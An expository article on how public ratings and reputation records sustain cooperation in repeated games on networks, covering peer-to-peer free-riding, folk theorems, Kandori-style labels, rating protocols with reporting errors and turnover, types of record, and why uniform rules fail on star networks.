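# Ratings and Reputation as Incentives for Cooperation in Repeated Games on Networks

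## The free-rider problem on a network and the idea of a public rating

In game theory and the design of computer networks, a rating is a public label that sums up an agent's past conduct and that others consult before deciding how to treat it. An agent is anything that chooses its actions with its own payoff in view, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Ratings are one answer to the free-rider problem. When helping leaves the helper worse off and benefits somebody else, each participant does best by taking help and giving none, but if everyone does this, nobody gets help. With ratings, agents help those that have done their part and refuse those that have not, so an agent that fails to do its part now loses help later.

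The best-known cases of free-riding come from file-sharing networks, where users download from one another's computers instead of from a central server. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cite measurements of the Gnutella network. In 2000, about 70% of its users offered no files, and the top 1% provided roughly 37% of all the files on offer. By 2005, 85% of users were free-riders. Most Gnutella users clearly did not fit engineers' traditional assumption that users obediently run the protocol as written, even against their own interest. The other 15% still shared files, perhaps because some people enjoy giving. Most of the theory assumes agents have no such generosity.

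### The sharing game

Xu, Song and van der Schaar (2013), in *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents*, put the problem on a network. There are N agents, and a fixed set of links determines who is whose neighbour. In every period each agent i picks, for each neighbour j, a number between 0 and 1: how much it gives to j. It may give a lot to one neighbour and nothing to another. Its payoff for the period is

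u_i = b_i(what the neighbours give to i) − (the sum of what i gives to the neighbours).

Each unit given lowers the giver's payoff by 1. The benefit b_i rises with what the agent receives but is concave, so each further unit adds less.

The running example is cooperative estimation. Each agent measures a changing quantity with random error and can improve its estimate by averaging in its neighbours' readings, but sending a reading uses the sender's transmission power. If the error has a variance of 4, receiving x units in total is worth approximately 4 − 4/(1 + x). The first unit is worth 2, the second 0.67 and the third 0.33.

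Suppose the agents play only once. Agent i's benefit depends entirely on what others send, which i cannot influence. Giving only raises i's own cost, so giving zero is a dominant choice, meaning it is best whatever the others do. The same is true for every agent, so whatever the shape of the network, the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no agent gains by departing alone) is the one in which nobody shares anything.

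The waste appears even with two linked agents. If each gives one unit, each ends up with 2 − 1 = 1. If neither gives, both have 0. If only one gives, the giver has −1 and the other has 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma because both do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

### What repetition changes

Now suppose the same two agents meet every period, with no fixed end. An agent's discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A payoff of 1 in every period is therefore worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ). The discount factor reflects both the agent's patience and its chance of still being around. Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, multiply the two, so an agent with a patience of 0.95, in a community that loses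 a tenth of its members each period, has δ = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

Suppose both agents give one unit each period as long as both have always done so, and give nothing ever again after the first lapse. An agent that keeps to this rule collects 1/(1 − δ). An agent that stops giving collects 2 today, because it receives its partner's unit and gives nothing, and 0 in every later period. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, compliance is worth 5, which is more than the 2 from cheating. At δ = 0.4, it is worth only about 1.67, so the agent cheats.

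For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δb ≥ c. This is an incentive constraint, a condition that must hold for an agent to gain more in the long run by following the recommendation than by deviating. Here, tomorrow's benefit, discounted by one period, must be at least as large as today's cost.

A threat deters only if the agent making it would carry it out. Here the agent would, because once the partner has stopped giving for good, giving nothing is the best reply. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this construction, a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, to James Friedman. They also present a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, where defection in every period is the only equilibrium below δ = 1/2 and many others appear at exactly 1/2.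 Cooperation also depends on the players not knowing which period is the last. If both knew, neither would give anything in that period, because there would be no future cooperation to lose. Their choices in the period before would then have no effect on what followed, so neither would give in that period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period.

### What a folk theorem leaves out

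The two-agent result is one of the results known as folk theorems. In Fudenberg and Maskin's classic version, any feasible payoffs that leave every player above its minimax point can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough. The minimax point is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. It is zero in the sharing game, because an agent's neighbours can withhold everything and the agent can then do the same. The theorem therefore covers any feasible arrangement that gives every agent a positive payoff.

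In the basic proof, everyone plays the agreed actions until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to its minimax payoff forever. If δ is close enough to 1, this permanent loss outweighs the one-period gain from deviating. In many games, however, punishing also hurts the punisher. Fudenberg and Maskin address this by limiting how long punishment lasts and, with more than two players, by rewarding those who carried it out, which requires a technical condition on the payoffs. Punishment is easier to sustain in the two-agent sharing game, because withholding saves the punisher money.

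The theorem is less helpful than it sounds to someone building a system, because it does not determine which equilibrium the agents will play. If A gives a full unit every period and B gives only half a unit, A nets 0.33 per period and B nets 1.5. Both payoffs are above zero, so among patient agents (δ of at least 0.75 is enough) this is an equilibrium, just as the equal split is. Never sharing is also an equilibrium.

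A designer also cannot choose δ, which depends on the community's members. Zhang and colleagues contrast their work on this point with earlier studies of reputation, which characterised what is achievable as δ approaches 1. The earlier pair with δ = 0.4 is too impatient to sustain a full unit each, but a designer can ask them for less. If each gives x, the constraint becomes 0.4 × 4x/(1 + x) ≥ x, which holds for x up to 0.6. A designer working with the actual δ can find this limit, but a theorem about δ near 1 does not provide it. At x = 0.6, each agent nets 0.9 per period, close to the 1 that obedient agents would get. No sharing can be sustained when δ is 0.25 or lower.

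Computing an equilibrium can also be difficult. For two players, a fast algorithm based on the folk theorem can do it. For three or more players who discount the future, the task is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game with one fewer player, according to the survey of earlier work in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026). No fast general method is known even for two-player one-shot games. This is a worst-case result, and *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) notes that programs often solve such games quickly in practice.

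*Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) surveys folk theorems for agents who see only their neighbours, and finds that with enough patience the theorems usually hold under very weak conditions on who is linked to whom. This is encouraging for cooperation, but it doesn't show which networks support more of it. Differences between networks appear when researchers hold the discount factor δ fixed.

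### Direct and social reciprocation

Everything so far has relied on direct reciprocation between two agents, in which each responds only to behaviour it has itself experienced. The best-known form is tit-for-tat, the strategy of giving in the first period and then doing whatever the partner did in the previous one. Suppose one agent skips a single gift to a tit-for-tat partner and then returns to tit-for-tat itself. From then on, each gives only in the periods when the other doesn't, and the agent that skipped receives 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. This stream is worth as much as steady cooperation when δ = 1/2 and less than steady cooperation when δ is higher, so the threshold for δ is the same as under permanent punishment.

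BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, uses a tit-for-tat mechanism. Feldman and Chuang report that one measurement study found more cooperation on BitTorrent than on other file-sharing networks, but another found that a free-rider could finish its download as quickly as a contributor.

Now suppose three agents' needs run in a circle. A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A, but no two of them can trade. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2, so each agent gains 1 per period if everyone helps. *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Feldman, Lai and colleagues, 2004) uses a circle like this to show what agents cannot learn from private records. C cannot use tit-for-tat to decide whether to help A, because A has never had anything C needs and so C has no past treatment to copy. A also has no reason to fear retaliation from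 B, who can never help A and so has no help to withhold. If all three go only by how the others have treated them, nobody helps.

If C can see how A treated B, the free-rider problem goes away. Treating an agent according to how it behaved toward others is called social reciprocation, or indirect reciprocity in biology. A rating can summarize that behavior in one label. A is "good" as long as it helps B and becomes "bad" when it refuses, and C helps A only while A is good. A now chooses between getting 1 per period for as long as it helps and getting 2 today with nothing afterwards. The two-agent pair faced the same choice, so δ ≥ 1/2 is again enough to keep A helping.

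When C refuses a bad A, C's own label must not become bad. Sigmund (2015) explains in *The basis of morality* that agents would otherwise do best to protect their own labels by never refusing anyone, and exploiters would go unpunished.

Punishment could reach A without a rating. B, getting nothing from A, could stop helping C, and C could then stop helping A. But this takes one period longer, during which A keeps receiving help, so the required δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. B and C also lose their own exchange, though neither was the first to stop helping. Sigmund cites an analysis by Boyd and Richerson that found such cycles of helping fragile for a similar reason, since help returns so indirectly that the cycle easily breaks.

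Direct reciprocation works less well in large populations, even when players' needs don't form a cycle. Feldman, Lai and colleagues simulated file-sharers who started with a mix of strategies and could switch to whichever scored best. The reciprocating strategy judged others only on its own dealings with them. Receiving help added 7 to a player's score and giving it subtracted 1, so full cooperation would have yielded 6 per round. A population of 60 reached 3.7, but a population of 120 reached only 0.5. Even the smaller group fell short, because a player who happened to ask the same partner for help twice in a row looked like a free-rider, however much it had helped others in between. Zhang and colleagues build one-sided interactions into their model with a gift-giving game in which only the agent that receives a request has a choice to make.

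### Who sees what

A rating can only be as accurate as the observations behind it. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees every action without error. Under imperfect monitoring, agents see a signal that is sometimes wrong, so a compliant agent is occasionally recorded as a deviator, or a deviator as compliant. When punishments are severe, a single error can end cooperation. Suppose observers misread each member of a pair 5% of the time, and the two stop sharing forever after the first observed lapse. Their sharing then ends after about ten periods on average, even if neither ever lapses. Patient players can often sustain cooperation despite errors if they use milder punishments. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, prove a folk theorem for noisy signals. Their central condition is, roughly, that the signals make it possible to tell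 one player's deviation from another's.

Monitoring is public if all agents see the same signal and private if each sees its own, whether or not the signals contain errors. Under local monitoring, each agent observes only its neighbours' actions. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) classes local monitoring as both private and imperfect. In some models, an agent sees everything its neighbour does. In others, it sees only what the neighbour does toward it, so in the circle, C would not see how A treats B.

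Xu and colleagues assume an intermediate case in which signals are "locally public". Each agent generates a signal recording whether it followed its recommendation, which all of its neighbours and nobody else can see. They need this assumption because an agent that sees a neighbour withhold help can't tell from its own experience alone whether the neighbour is free-riding or properly punishing somebody else's lapse. With the signal, everyone in the neighbourhood can tell which it is and reaches the same conclusion.

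The corresponding solution concept is perfect public equilibrium. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007), in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, define a public strategy as one that depends only on the history of public signals and ignores the player's private record of its own past actions. In a perfect public equilibrium, every player uses such a strategy, and after every possible public history no player can gain by switching to another. Players therefore don't have to form beliefs about what the others have privately seen. A rating compresses the history further. Twenty periods of a "complied or didn't" signal allow 2²⁰ histories, more than a million, and a two-level rating reduces them to two.

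### What a planner would know and do

A planner, in this literature, is a central party that knows every link and every agent's benefit function, monitors every action and can communicate with everyone. If the agents were obedient, the planner would only need to set the amount each agent receives so that the benefit of the last unit equals its cost. In the estimation example, each agent would receive one unit in total, however many neighbours supply it. With self-interested agents, the planner must also check that every agent's incentive constraint holds at those amounts, and adjust the amounts where it fails. Then, in every period, it records who complied, updates the ratings and announces them.

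Zhang and colleagues consider a central monitor impractical for a large community, because the burden of watching members and treating them accordingly grows with their number. The networks that Xu and colleagues study have no such monitor, and agents can communicate only with their neighbours. Obedient agents could still work out among themselves what each should receive, since this depends only on an agent's own benefit and its neighbours' costs. It is harder to replace the monitor's role in watching agents and announcing what they did, because someone still has to tell C how A treated B.

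## How ratings work when one authority keeps them and partners are random

In the earliest formal designs, a central authority watches each agent, assigns it a label, and shows that label to the agent's next partner. These designs also assume random matching, meaning that an agent's partner each period is drawn at random from the whole population.

When partners are random, two agents in a large population may never meet twice, so the victim of a cheat may be unable to retaliate and strangers must punish the cheat instead. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, described two ways they could do this. In one, agents know only their own experience, and defection spreads from victim to victim. In the other, every agent carries a label. Xiao and van der Schaar, in *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*, trace rating mechanisms back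 to Kandori's paper.

### Labels that travel with the agent

*Community enforcement using modal actions* (Jindani, 2019) describes Kandori's scheme, in which an agent's label is the number of periods for which others should still punish it. For example, in the two-agent sharing game, mutual giving earns each agent 1 and withholding from a giver earns 2. Agents with label 0 are in good standing and give to each other. If one of them withholds, the authority sets its label to, say, 2. For the next two periods, its partners see the label and give it nothing, and it gives nothing either. The label falls by one each period, so after two periods the agent is back in good standing. If a partner gives to the punished agent during those two periods, the authority sets that partner's label to 2 as well.

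An agent who cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in each of the next two periods, so cheating is unprofitable if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least about 0.62. Three periods of punishment lower the threshold to about 0.54, and permanent punishment lowers it to 0.5, the same as for a fixed pair. Partners do better by carrying out the punishment, because giving to an agent under punishment would lower their own payoff by 1, bring nothing in return and get them punished too.

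Labels also reduce the history needed to judge a refusal. Suppose C learns that A refused B. Without labels, whether A did wrong depends on whether B deserved it, which depends on how B treated somebody earlier and whether that agent deserved it, and so on back to the start. Jindani points out that the amount of history an agent would need grows without limit over time. With labels, the authority needs only B's label when A refused, because that label already shows whether B deserved it. *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) describes a similar scheme, with labels called statuses.

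Kandori proved a folk theorem for labelled agents. If the labels change in a systematic way, a community of sufficiently patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. Jindani notes that the proof covers almost all games, not all. Under some matching rules, an agent may expect to meet one punished partner after another. If punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, the game must allow some way to reward the agents who do it.

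Mutually beneficial outcomes can be very unequal. In one example in *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007), two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −3. One agent, the king, defects against everybody, while the others, the serfs, cooperate with him and with one another. A serf accepts −3 from the king because refusing would end its cooperation with the other serfs. With δ of at least 0.9, nobody gains by deviating. The king gets 4 under this community enforcement, but he could average at most 2.8 in a lasting relationship with a single serf, who would have to average at least 0.

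In his model, Kandori assumes there is what Jindani calls an information clearinghouse, which recognises every deviation and labels the agent responsible. He wrote in his conclusion that perhaps the most important question he had left unanswered was how a community would transmit the information in the labels.

### A rating protocol with errors and turnover

Zhang, Park and van der Schaar kept the clearinghouse but allowed it to receive wrong reports, and let members come and go. In their gift-giving game, every agent makes one request per period and receives one, usually from an agent other than the one it asked. The agent making a request is the client, and the agent receiving it is the server. If the server fulfils the request, the client gains b and the server loses c, where b > c. If the server declines, both get 0.

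Each agent holds a rating from 0 to L. A norm specifies whether the server should fulfil the client's request, given both agents' ratings. After each meeting, the client reports what the server did. If the report matches the norm, the server's rating rises by one step, up to L. Otherwise it drops to 0. A report is wrong with probability ε. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the agents leave, and the same number of newcomers arrive with rating L. This starting rating tempts low-rated agents to leave and re-enter under a new name.

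Now suppose that everybody follows the norm. Any member can still fall to 0 through a wrong report, and the chance is ε whatever the member's current rating. The fraction of members with rating 0 is therefore (1 − α)ε, since only members who stay can carry the bad rating into the next period. To have rating 1, a member must have had rating 0 one period earlier, stayed, and received a correct report. The fraction at each step is thus (1 − α)(1 − ε) times the fraction one step below. Zhang and colleagues write η(θ) for the fraction with rating θ and obtain

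η(θ) = (1 − α)^(θ+1) × (1 − ε)^θ × ε, for every rating below L, and

η(L) = [(1 − α)^(L+1) × (1 − ε)^L × ε + α] / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − ε)].

This is the stationary distribution, which stays the same from one period to the next. The community reaches it within L + 1 periods from any starting point.

Their standard example has α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. With ratings from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), the formulas give 18.0% of members at rating 0 at any moment, 13.0% at rating 1, 9.3% at rating 2 and 59.7% at rating 3, even though nobody has broken a rule.

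Members' ability to regain a good rating matters a great deal. If a single bad report gave a member a permanent bad rating, the same error and turnover rates would leave only 36% of members in good standing, and without newcomers the figure would fall to zero. Xiao and van der Schaar criticise Kandori's scheme on these grounds, but according to Jindani, Kandori's labels expire. The criticism applies better to Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, whose proof uses permanent punishment.

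### When following the norm pays

The simplest useful norm has two ratings, 0 and 1. Servers fulfil requests from clients with rating 1 and refuse clients with rating 0, whatever their own rating. Let V(1) and V(0) be the long-run payoffs of an agent that starts the next period with rating 1 or 0. A server facing a client with rating 1 compares

- serving: −c + δ[(1 − ε)V(1) + εV(0)]
- refusing: δ[(1 − ε)V(0) + εV(1)]

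Serving is at least as good when δ(1 − 2ε)[V(1) − V(0)] ≥ c.

The gap V(1) − V(0) is exactly b. In the next period, an agent with rating 1 gets b from its server and an agent with rating 0 gets nothing. Their own duties as servers are identical, and if both comply they have the same chance of having rating 1 the period after. The difference between them therefore lasts one period, and the condition becomes

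δ(1 − 2ε)b ≥ c.

For a fixed pair of agents who observe each other perfectly, the condition for cooperation was δb ≥ c. Wrong reports shrink the left-hand side because they sometimes let an agent that refuses to serve keep its rating and sometimes make a compliant server lose its rating. At ε = 1/2, a report carries no information, so cooperation is impossible.

Zhang and colleagues set patience at 0.8, and a tenth of members leave each period, so δ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With b = 10, agents follow the norm as long as serving lowers their payoff by no more than 0.72 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.32. Perfect reports would raise that limit to 7.2. If serving lowers their payoff by 1, the norm holds until about 43% of reports are wrong.

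Agents also need a reason to refuse a client with rating 0. Refusing saves the server c and, because the norm calls for it, raises or preserves the server's rating. Serving such a client would probably lower the server's rating to 0.

When serving is cheap, this norm is harsher than it needs to be. Two ratings allow 16 different norms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that only four of them can ever be the best available. Their formulas give these figures for the example with b = 10:

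| When servers refuse | Highest cost c at which agents comply | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Only when server and client both have rating 0 | 0.72 | 96.8% |
| Only when the server has rating 1 and the client 0 | 3.84 | 85.2% |
| Whenever the client has rating 0 | 4.32 | 82.0% |
| Always | any | 0% |

A designer should pick the highest row that the actual cost allows. At c = 1, this is the second row, where low-rated agents serve one another but high-rated agents refuse to serve them. The average payoff is 7.67 per period, compared with 7.38 under the third row and 9 if everybody served everybody.

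Such a norm can't reach 9 while reports contain errors. If servers treated all clients alike, nobody would have a reason to give up c to keep a high rating. Some clients must therefore go without service, and in equilibrium all of them are innocent. Xiao and van der Schaar note that greater patience doesn't remove this loss as long as the recommendation depends only on current ratings.

Adding rating levels sometimes raises the best achievable payoff a little and never lowers it, because a designer can always treat an extra level like the one below it. At c = 0.5, a third level increases the fraction of fulfilled requests from 96.8% to 97.7%, because servers then refuse only when their own rating is 1 and the client's is 0.

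A designer could also use the extra ratings to lengthen the punishment, but this weakens the incentive to comply for agents with the lowest rating. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 3 and servers fulfil requests only from clients with rating 3. An agent that drops to 0 must then comply three times in a row before anybody serves it, much as if it had a Kandori label of 3. In the running example, agents with rating 2 or 3 would now comply at any cost up to 8.24, almost twice the earlier limit. But an agent with rating 0 complies only if the cost is 1.43 or less, because its first reward is three periods away and a wrong report could send it back to 0 before then. The norm requires agents with every rating to serve, so it holds only if the cost is 1.43 or less. Servers also turn away 40% of clients instead of 18%.

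When more members leave each period, everybody cares less about the future and has less incentive to serve. But newcomers arrive with the top rating, so higher turnover also leaves fewer members stuck with the lowest one. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, average payoffs tended to rise with turnover until cooperation collapsed.

### What a record has to contain

Under all of these norms, the keeper of the ratings must check the client's rating before judging the server, because refusing a client with rating 1 violates the norm, while refusing a client with rating 0 is required. If the keeper recorded only whether the agent served or refused, it could not tell these two refusals apart.

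A's refusal would then damage its record equally whether the client was good or bad, and would save A the same cost c. Whatever its own record, A would have the same reason to serve a good client as a bad one, so it would serve both or refuse both. If all agents reason this way, a good record brings no extra service, and no agent will incur c to earn one.

The biological literature on indirect reciprocity calls this type of record an image score, which goes up when an agent helps and down when it refuses. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, make the same objection. An agent using image scoring helps partners with good scores and refuses the others, but a partner's score doesn't affect the agent's own future, so the agent can do this in equilibrium only if it is exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Game theorists have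 built equilibria on such indifference. Jindani cites one by Takahashi in which agents see their partners' past actions and never strictly prefer punishing to not punishing. Any small change in costs would upset that indifference, so it is a poor basis for a system with real users.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), a later paper by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, sorts records by what goes into them. A first-order record depends only on the agent's own past actions. A second-order record also depends on what the agent's partners did in those same meetings. An interdependent record can also use the partners' own records, as in the schemes of Kandori, of Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, and of Zhang and colleagues. The paper gives eBay as an example of a first-order system, because users can't find out how a seller's past partners behaved. On Airbnb, users can look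 up the feedback that someone's past partners received.

Second-order records are enough in games where both partners act. Suppose two agents in good standing cooperate when they meet, and both defect if either is in bad standing. If A properly punishes a partner, A's record shows that both defected, whereas if A cheats, it shows that only A defected. The partner's action reveals the partner's rating, so the keeper can distinguish punishment from cheating without looking that rating up. The keeper moves an agent from good to bad standing only after a meeting in which one side defected and the other cooperated, and restores it after a fixed number of meetings in which both defected.

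Clark and colleagues use this construction to prove a folk theorem. As lifetimes become long and recording errors rare, the fraction of agents who take the desired action approaches 100%, provided that when both partners take it, each gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them. For example, cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma.

This shortcut doesn't work in the gift-giving game. The client makes no choice, so the keeper has no partner's action to record and needs the client's rating instead. A related problem arises in a two-sided game if one partner can act before the other has a chance to respond. Clark and colleagues show that first-order and second-order records then can't sustain cooperation in any equilibrium where agents strictly prefer to comply, but that their scheme still works if the keeper uses the partner's record.

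Jindani's model does without the clearinghouse by having each agent meet at least three partners in every period instead of one. If A refuses B while B's other partners cooperate with B, A is probably cheating. If the others refuse B and A does not, A is failing to punish. To judge A, a future partner needs to know only whether A recently acted differently from the majority, and in Jindani's worked prisoner's dilemma the partner has to look back only one period. Somebody still has to find out what the majority did, which Jindani imagines happening through gossip in a town. The scheme also fails if mistaken observations are the only source of error, because agents would then explain every odd report as a mistake and punish nobody.

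### Games in which an agent's own acts are enough

First-order records are much easier to collect, but whether they suffice depends on how the temptation to defect varies with what the partner does. Clark and colleagues scale the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. An agent that defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore gains an agent g against a cooperator and saves it l against a defector.

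If g is at least as large as l, no first-order record can sustain any cooperation in a strict equilibrium, meaning one in which every agent strictly prefers its prescribed action. A defection harms the agent's record by the same amount whoever the partner is. An agent willing to give up g to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore also give up l, which is no larger, to cooperate with a defector, so it would never punish anybody. First-order records also fail when both partners can give to each other at a fixed cost, because g and l are then equal, as in the two-agent sharing game, where g = l = 1.

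If l is larger than g, an agent can find it worthwhile both to cooperate with cooperators and to defect on defectors. Clark and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is far more dangerous for an animal alone. Their 2021 paper adds the example of price competition between two firms. In competition over quantities, g is typically larger than l.

An l larger than g isn't always enough for cooperation. The 2021 paper studies noisy records and requires equilibria to be coordination-proof, which means two partners never play one outcome when both would prefer another self-enforcing one. Under these conditions, if lives are long and errors are rare, nearly full cooperation is possible when l exceeds g and either g is below 1 or l exceeds g + g². Otherwise everybody always defects. For example, any l above 0.5 is enough when g = 0.5, but l must exceed 3.75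 when g = 1.5.

The second condition arises because, when g is 1 or more, some agents must cooperate with everybody, including known defectors. Clark and colleagues call these agents "supercooperators", and call agents who cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate "preciprocators". S and P are the fractions of supercooperators and preciprocators in the population.

A lifelong defector earns 1 + g whenever it meets a supercooperator and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is S(1 + g). This must stay below 1, or newcomers would do best to defect all their lives. The incentive to cooperate, combined with the way records evolve in a steady population, also requires P + S(l − g) > g. Without supercooperators this reduces to P > g, which is impossible once g reaches 1. At g = 1.5, the first condition requires S to be below 0.4. If l = 3, the left-hand side of the second inequality is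 then below 1.2, but it must exceed 1.5. If l = 4, it can approach 1.6, so cooperation becomes possible.

In the equilibrium that Clark and colleagues construct for this case, agents start as defectors. After a set number of recorded defections they become preciprocators, after more they become supercooperators, and after one more they defect forever. Supercooperators cooperate even with defectors to avoid permanent defection. Because they rarely add to their records, few of them become permanent defectors, and preciprocators meet fewer defectors whom they have to punish. The construction proves that cooperation is possible, but an online marketplace would probably struggle to explain these rules to its users.

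The 2019 paper studies a rule that users could understand. Each agent's record is a count of their defections, and two agents cooperate if both counts are below a limit K. If K is too low, errors and justified punishments raise almost everybody's count to K, but if it is too high, newcomers can cheat many times before being punished.

Suppose an agent with K − 1 defections meets a partner over the limit. The rule requires it to defect, but that would put it over the limit for good. Cooperating would lower its payoff by l but save its standing. Let μ be the fraction of agents below the limit. With long lives and rare errors, the agent's standing is worth μ + μ² + μ³ + ... = μ/(1 − μ), because it earns 1 each time it meets a cooperator and loses its standing the first time it meets a defector. It follows the rule only if l is larger than this, so μ can't exceed l/(1 + l). To keep newcomers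 from wanting to cheat, μ must also be larger than g.

The counting rule therefore works only if g < l/(1 + l), and even then some agents are always over the limit. At g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most 71% of agents are below the limit, so partners cooperate in at most about 51% of meetings. In the same game, second-order records allow almost everybody to cooperate if agents live long and errors are rare.

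First-order records can work much better if either partner can walk away, leaving both with less than they would get from cooperating. Walking away hurts a cheat, but nobody is tempted to do it to a cooperator. The keeper can then penalise cheating and ignore walking away, without having to judge whether a refusal was justified. Clark and colleagues prove that cooperation is possible in a prisoner's dilemma with such an exit. A marketplace can get some of this benefit by recording "declined to trade" separately from "took the money and sent nothing". This separation isn't possible in the gift-giving game, where declining to give is how a player cheats.

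### What the design takes for granted

The protocol of Zhang and colleagues is the most fully specified of these schemes, and its results depend on the following assumptions:

- **The keeper hears about every meeting.** Reports can contain random errors, but clients never lie or fail to report. Clark and colleagues point out that a client has no reason to lie about its server if the report doesn't affect the client's own record. It has no strong reason to tell the truth either.
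- **Every server sees its client's current rating and knows the norm.** Agents must also trust the keeper to apply the rules, since they can't check the ratings themselves. Nobody can hide or erase a bad rating.
- **Partners are random draws from a very large population.** Whatever an agent does, its next client and next server will have ratings in the proportions given by the stationary distribution. Agents can't choose their partners, and one agent's behaviour is too small to change anybody else's prospects.
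- **Anybody can serve anybody.** Every agent receives exactly one request per period and is able to fulfil it, so an agent with a low rating always has a chance to climb back.
- **All agents have the same benefit, cost and patience.** One condition then covers the whole community. In the running example, a member whose cost of serving was 5 would refuse every request under any of the two-rating norms.
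- **Agents expect one another to follow the norm.** As in the sharing game, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to give, and the ratings then have no effect.

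## Why centrally run rating schemes do not carry over to networks

On a network, each agent deals with the same few neighbours every period and sees little of what happens beyond them. A centrally designed rating scheme can fail in this setting because nobody can observe what the keeper of the ratings needs to know, or because nobody can compute how much each agent should give. It can also fail because the rules leave some agent better off quitting, even if everything is visible and the amounts are correct. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to examine the assumptions of the central design one at a time.

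### Interchangeable agents

All agents are alike in the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, so the designer can use one inequality to check whether the whole community will comply. On a network, agents with identical payoff functions can still be in very different positions.

Xu and colleagues show this with four agents playing the cooperative estimation game described earlier, in which an agent who receives S units of help gets a benefit of 4S/(1 + S) and giving each unit costs the giver 1. Total welfare is highest when each agent receives one unit. Each agent then gets a benefit of 2, for a total of 8, and the four units cost 4, so welfare is 8 − 4 = 4.

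In a ring, each agent has two neighbours and can give half a unit to each. Each agent then gives up 1, receives 2 and nets 1. Self-interested agents will cooperate if their discount factor δ satisfies 2δ ≥ 1, so δ = 0.5 is enough.

In a star, one agent (the centre) has links to the other three (the leaves), who have no other links. Each leaf can get its unit only from the centre, so the centre has to give 3 units. The centre needs only one unit itself, and gets a third of it from each leaf. Welfare is again 4, but the centre gives 3 units for a benefit of 2, while each leaf gives a third of a unit for the same benefit. Obedient agents would accept this, but a self-interested centre would refuse, however patient it was, because it loses 1 in every period.

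Once the centre stops giving, the leaves gain nothing by giving, so they stop too. The table shows these withdrawals in order and includes a uniform rule for comparison.

| Star with three leaves | Centre gives | Centre receives | Centre's payoff | Each leaf's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for obedient agents | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.67 | 4 |
| The centre quits | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.33 | 1 |
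| The leaves quit too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best uniform rule | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 3.47 |

This is purely a failure of incentives. The centre would still have quit even if a planner had computed the amounts correctly and watched every transfer.

The gift-giving protocol has the same problem on a star. All three leaves must send their requests to the centre, so the centre serves three clients per period to earn one service in return. With perfect reports, the centre complies only if δb ≥ 3c, instead of δb ≥ c. In the earlier example with b = 10 and δ = 0.72, the highest cost per request that the centre would accept falls from 7.2 to 2.4.

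### One rule for everybody

Suppose the designer treats the agents as interchangeable anyway and tells everyone to give x to each neighbour. Xu and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their payoff formula. The centre now gives and receives 3x, and each leaf gives and receives x, so total welfare is

W(x) = 12x/(1 + 3x) + 12x/(1 + x) − 6x.

The first term is the centre's benefit, the second is the leaves' combined benefit, and the third is everyone's cost. W peaks at about 3.47, 13% below the optimum, when x ≈ 0.62. The centre then gets nearly twice the efficient amount of help and each leaf gets too little. Everyone still gains, and nobody quits as long as δ is at least 0.72.

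So a uniform rule doesn't have to end cooperation in a star. A rule tuned for a different network is the greater danger. In the ring, the best x is 0.5, which works at δ = 0.6 because each agent's discounted benefit is 1.2 and its cost is 1. If the star adopts the same rule, the centre receives 1.5 units, worth 2.4, or 1.44 after discounting. Its cost is 1.5, so it stops cooperating, and then the leaves do too.

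A uniform rule works well when all agents have equal positions. If every agent has d neighbours and gives 1/d to each, every agent receives one unit and the network reaches the full obedient optimum at any δ of 0.5 or more.

A protocol tailored to the four-agent star reaches about 3.86, compared with 3.47 under the uniform rule. Tailoring helps little in a star with ten leaves, where most of the shortfall comes from the centre's self-interest. The obedient optimum there is 11. The uniform rule reaches 6.23 if agents don't discount the future, and no arrangement that leaves the centre at least as well off as quitting can exceed about 6.43.

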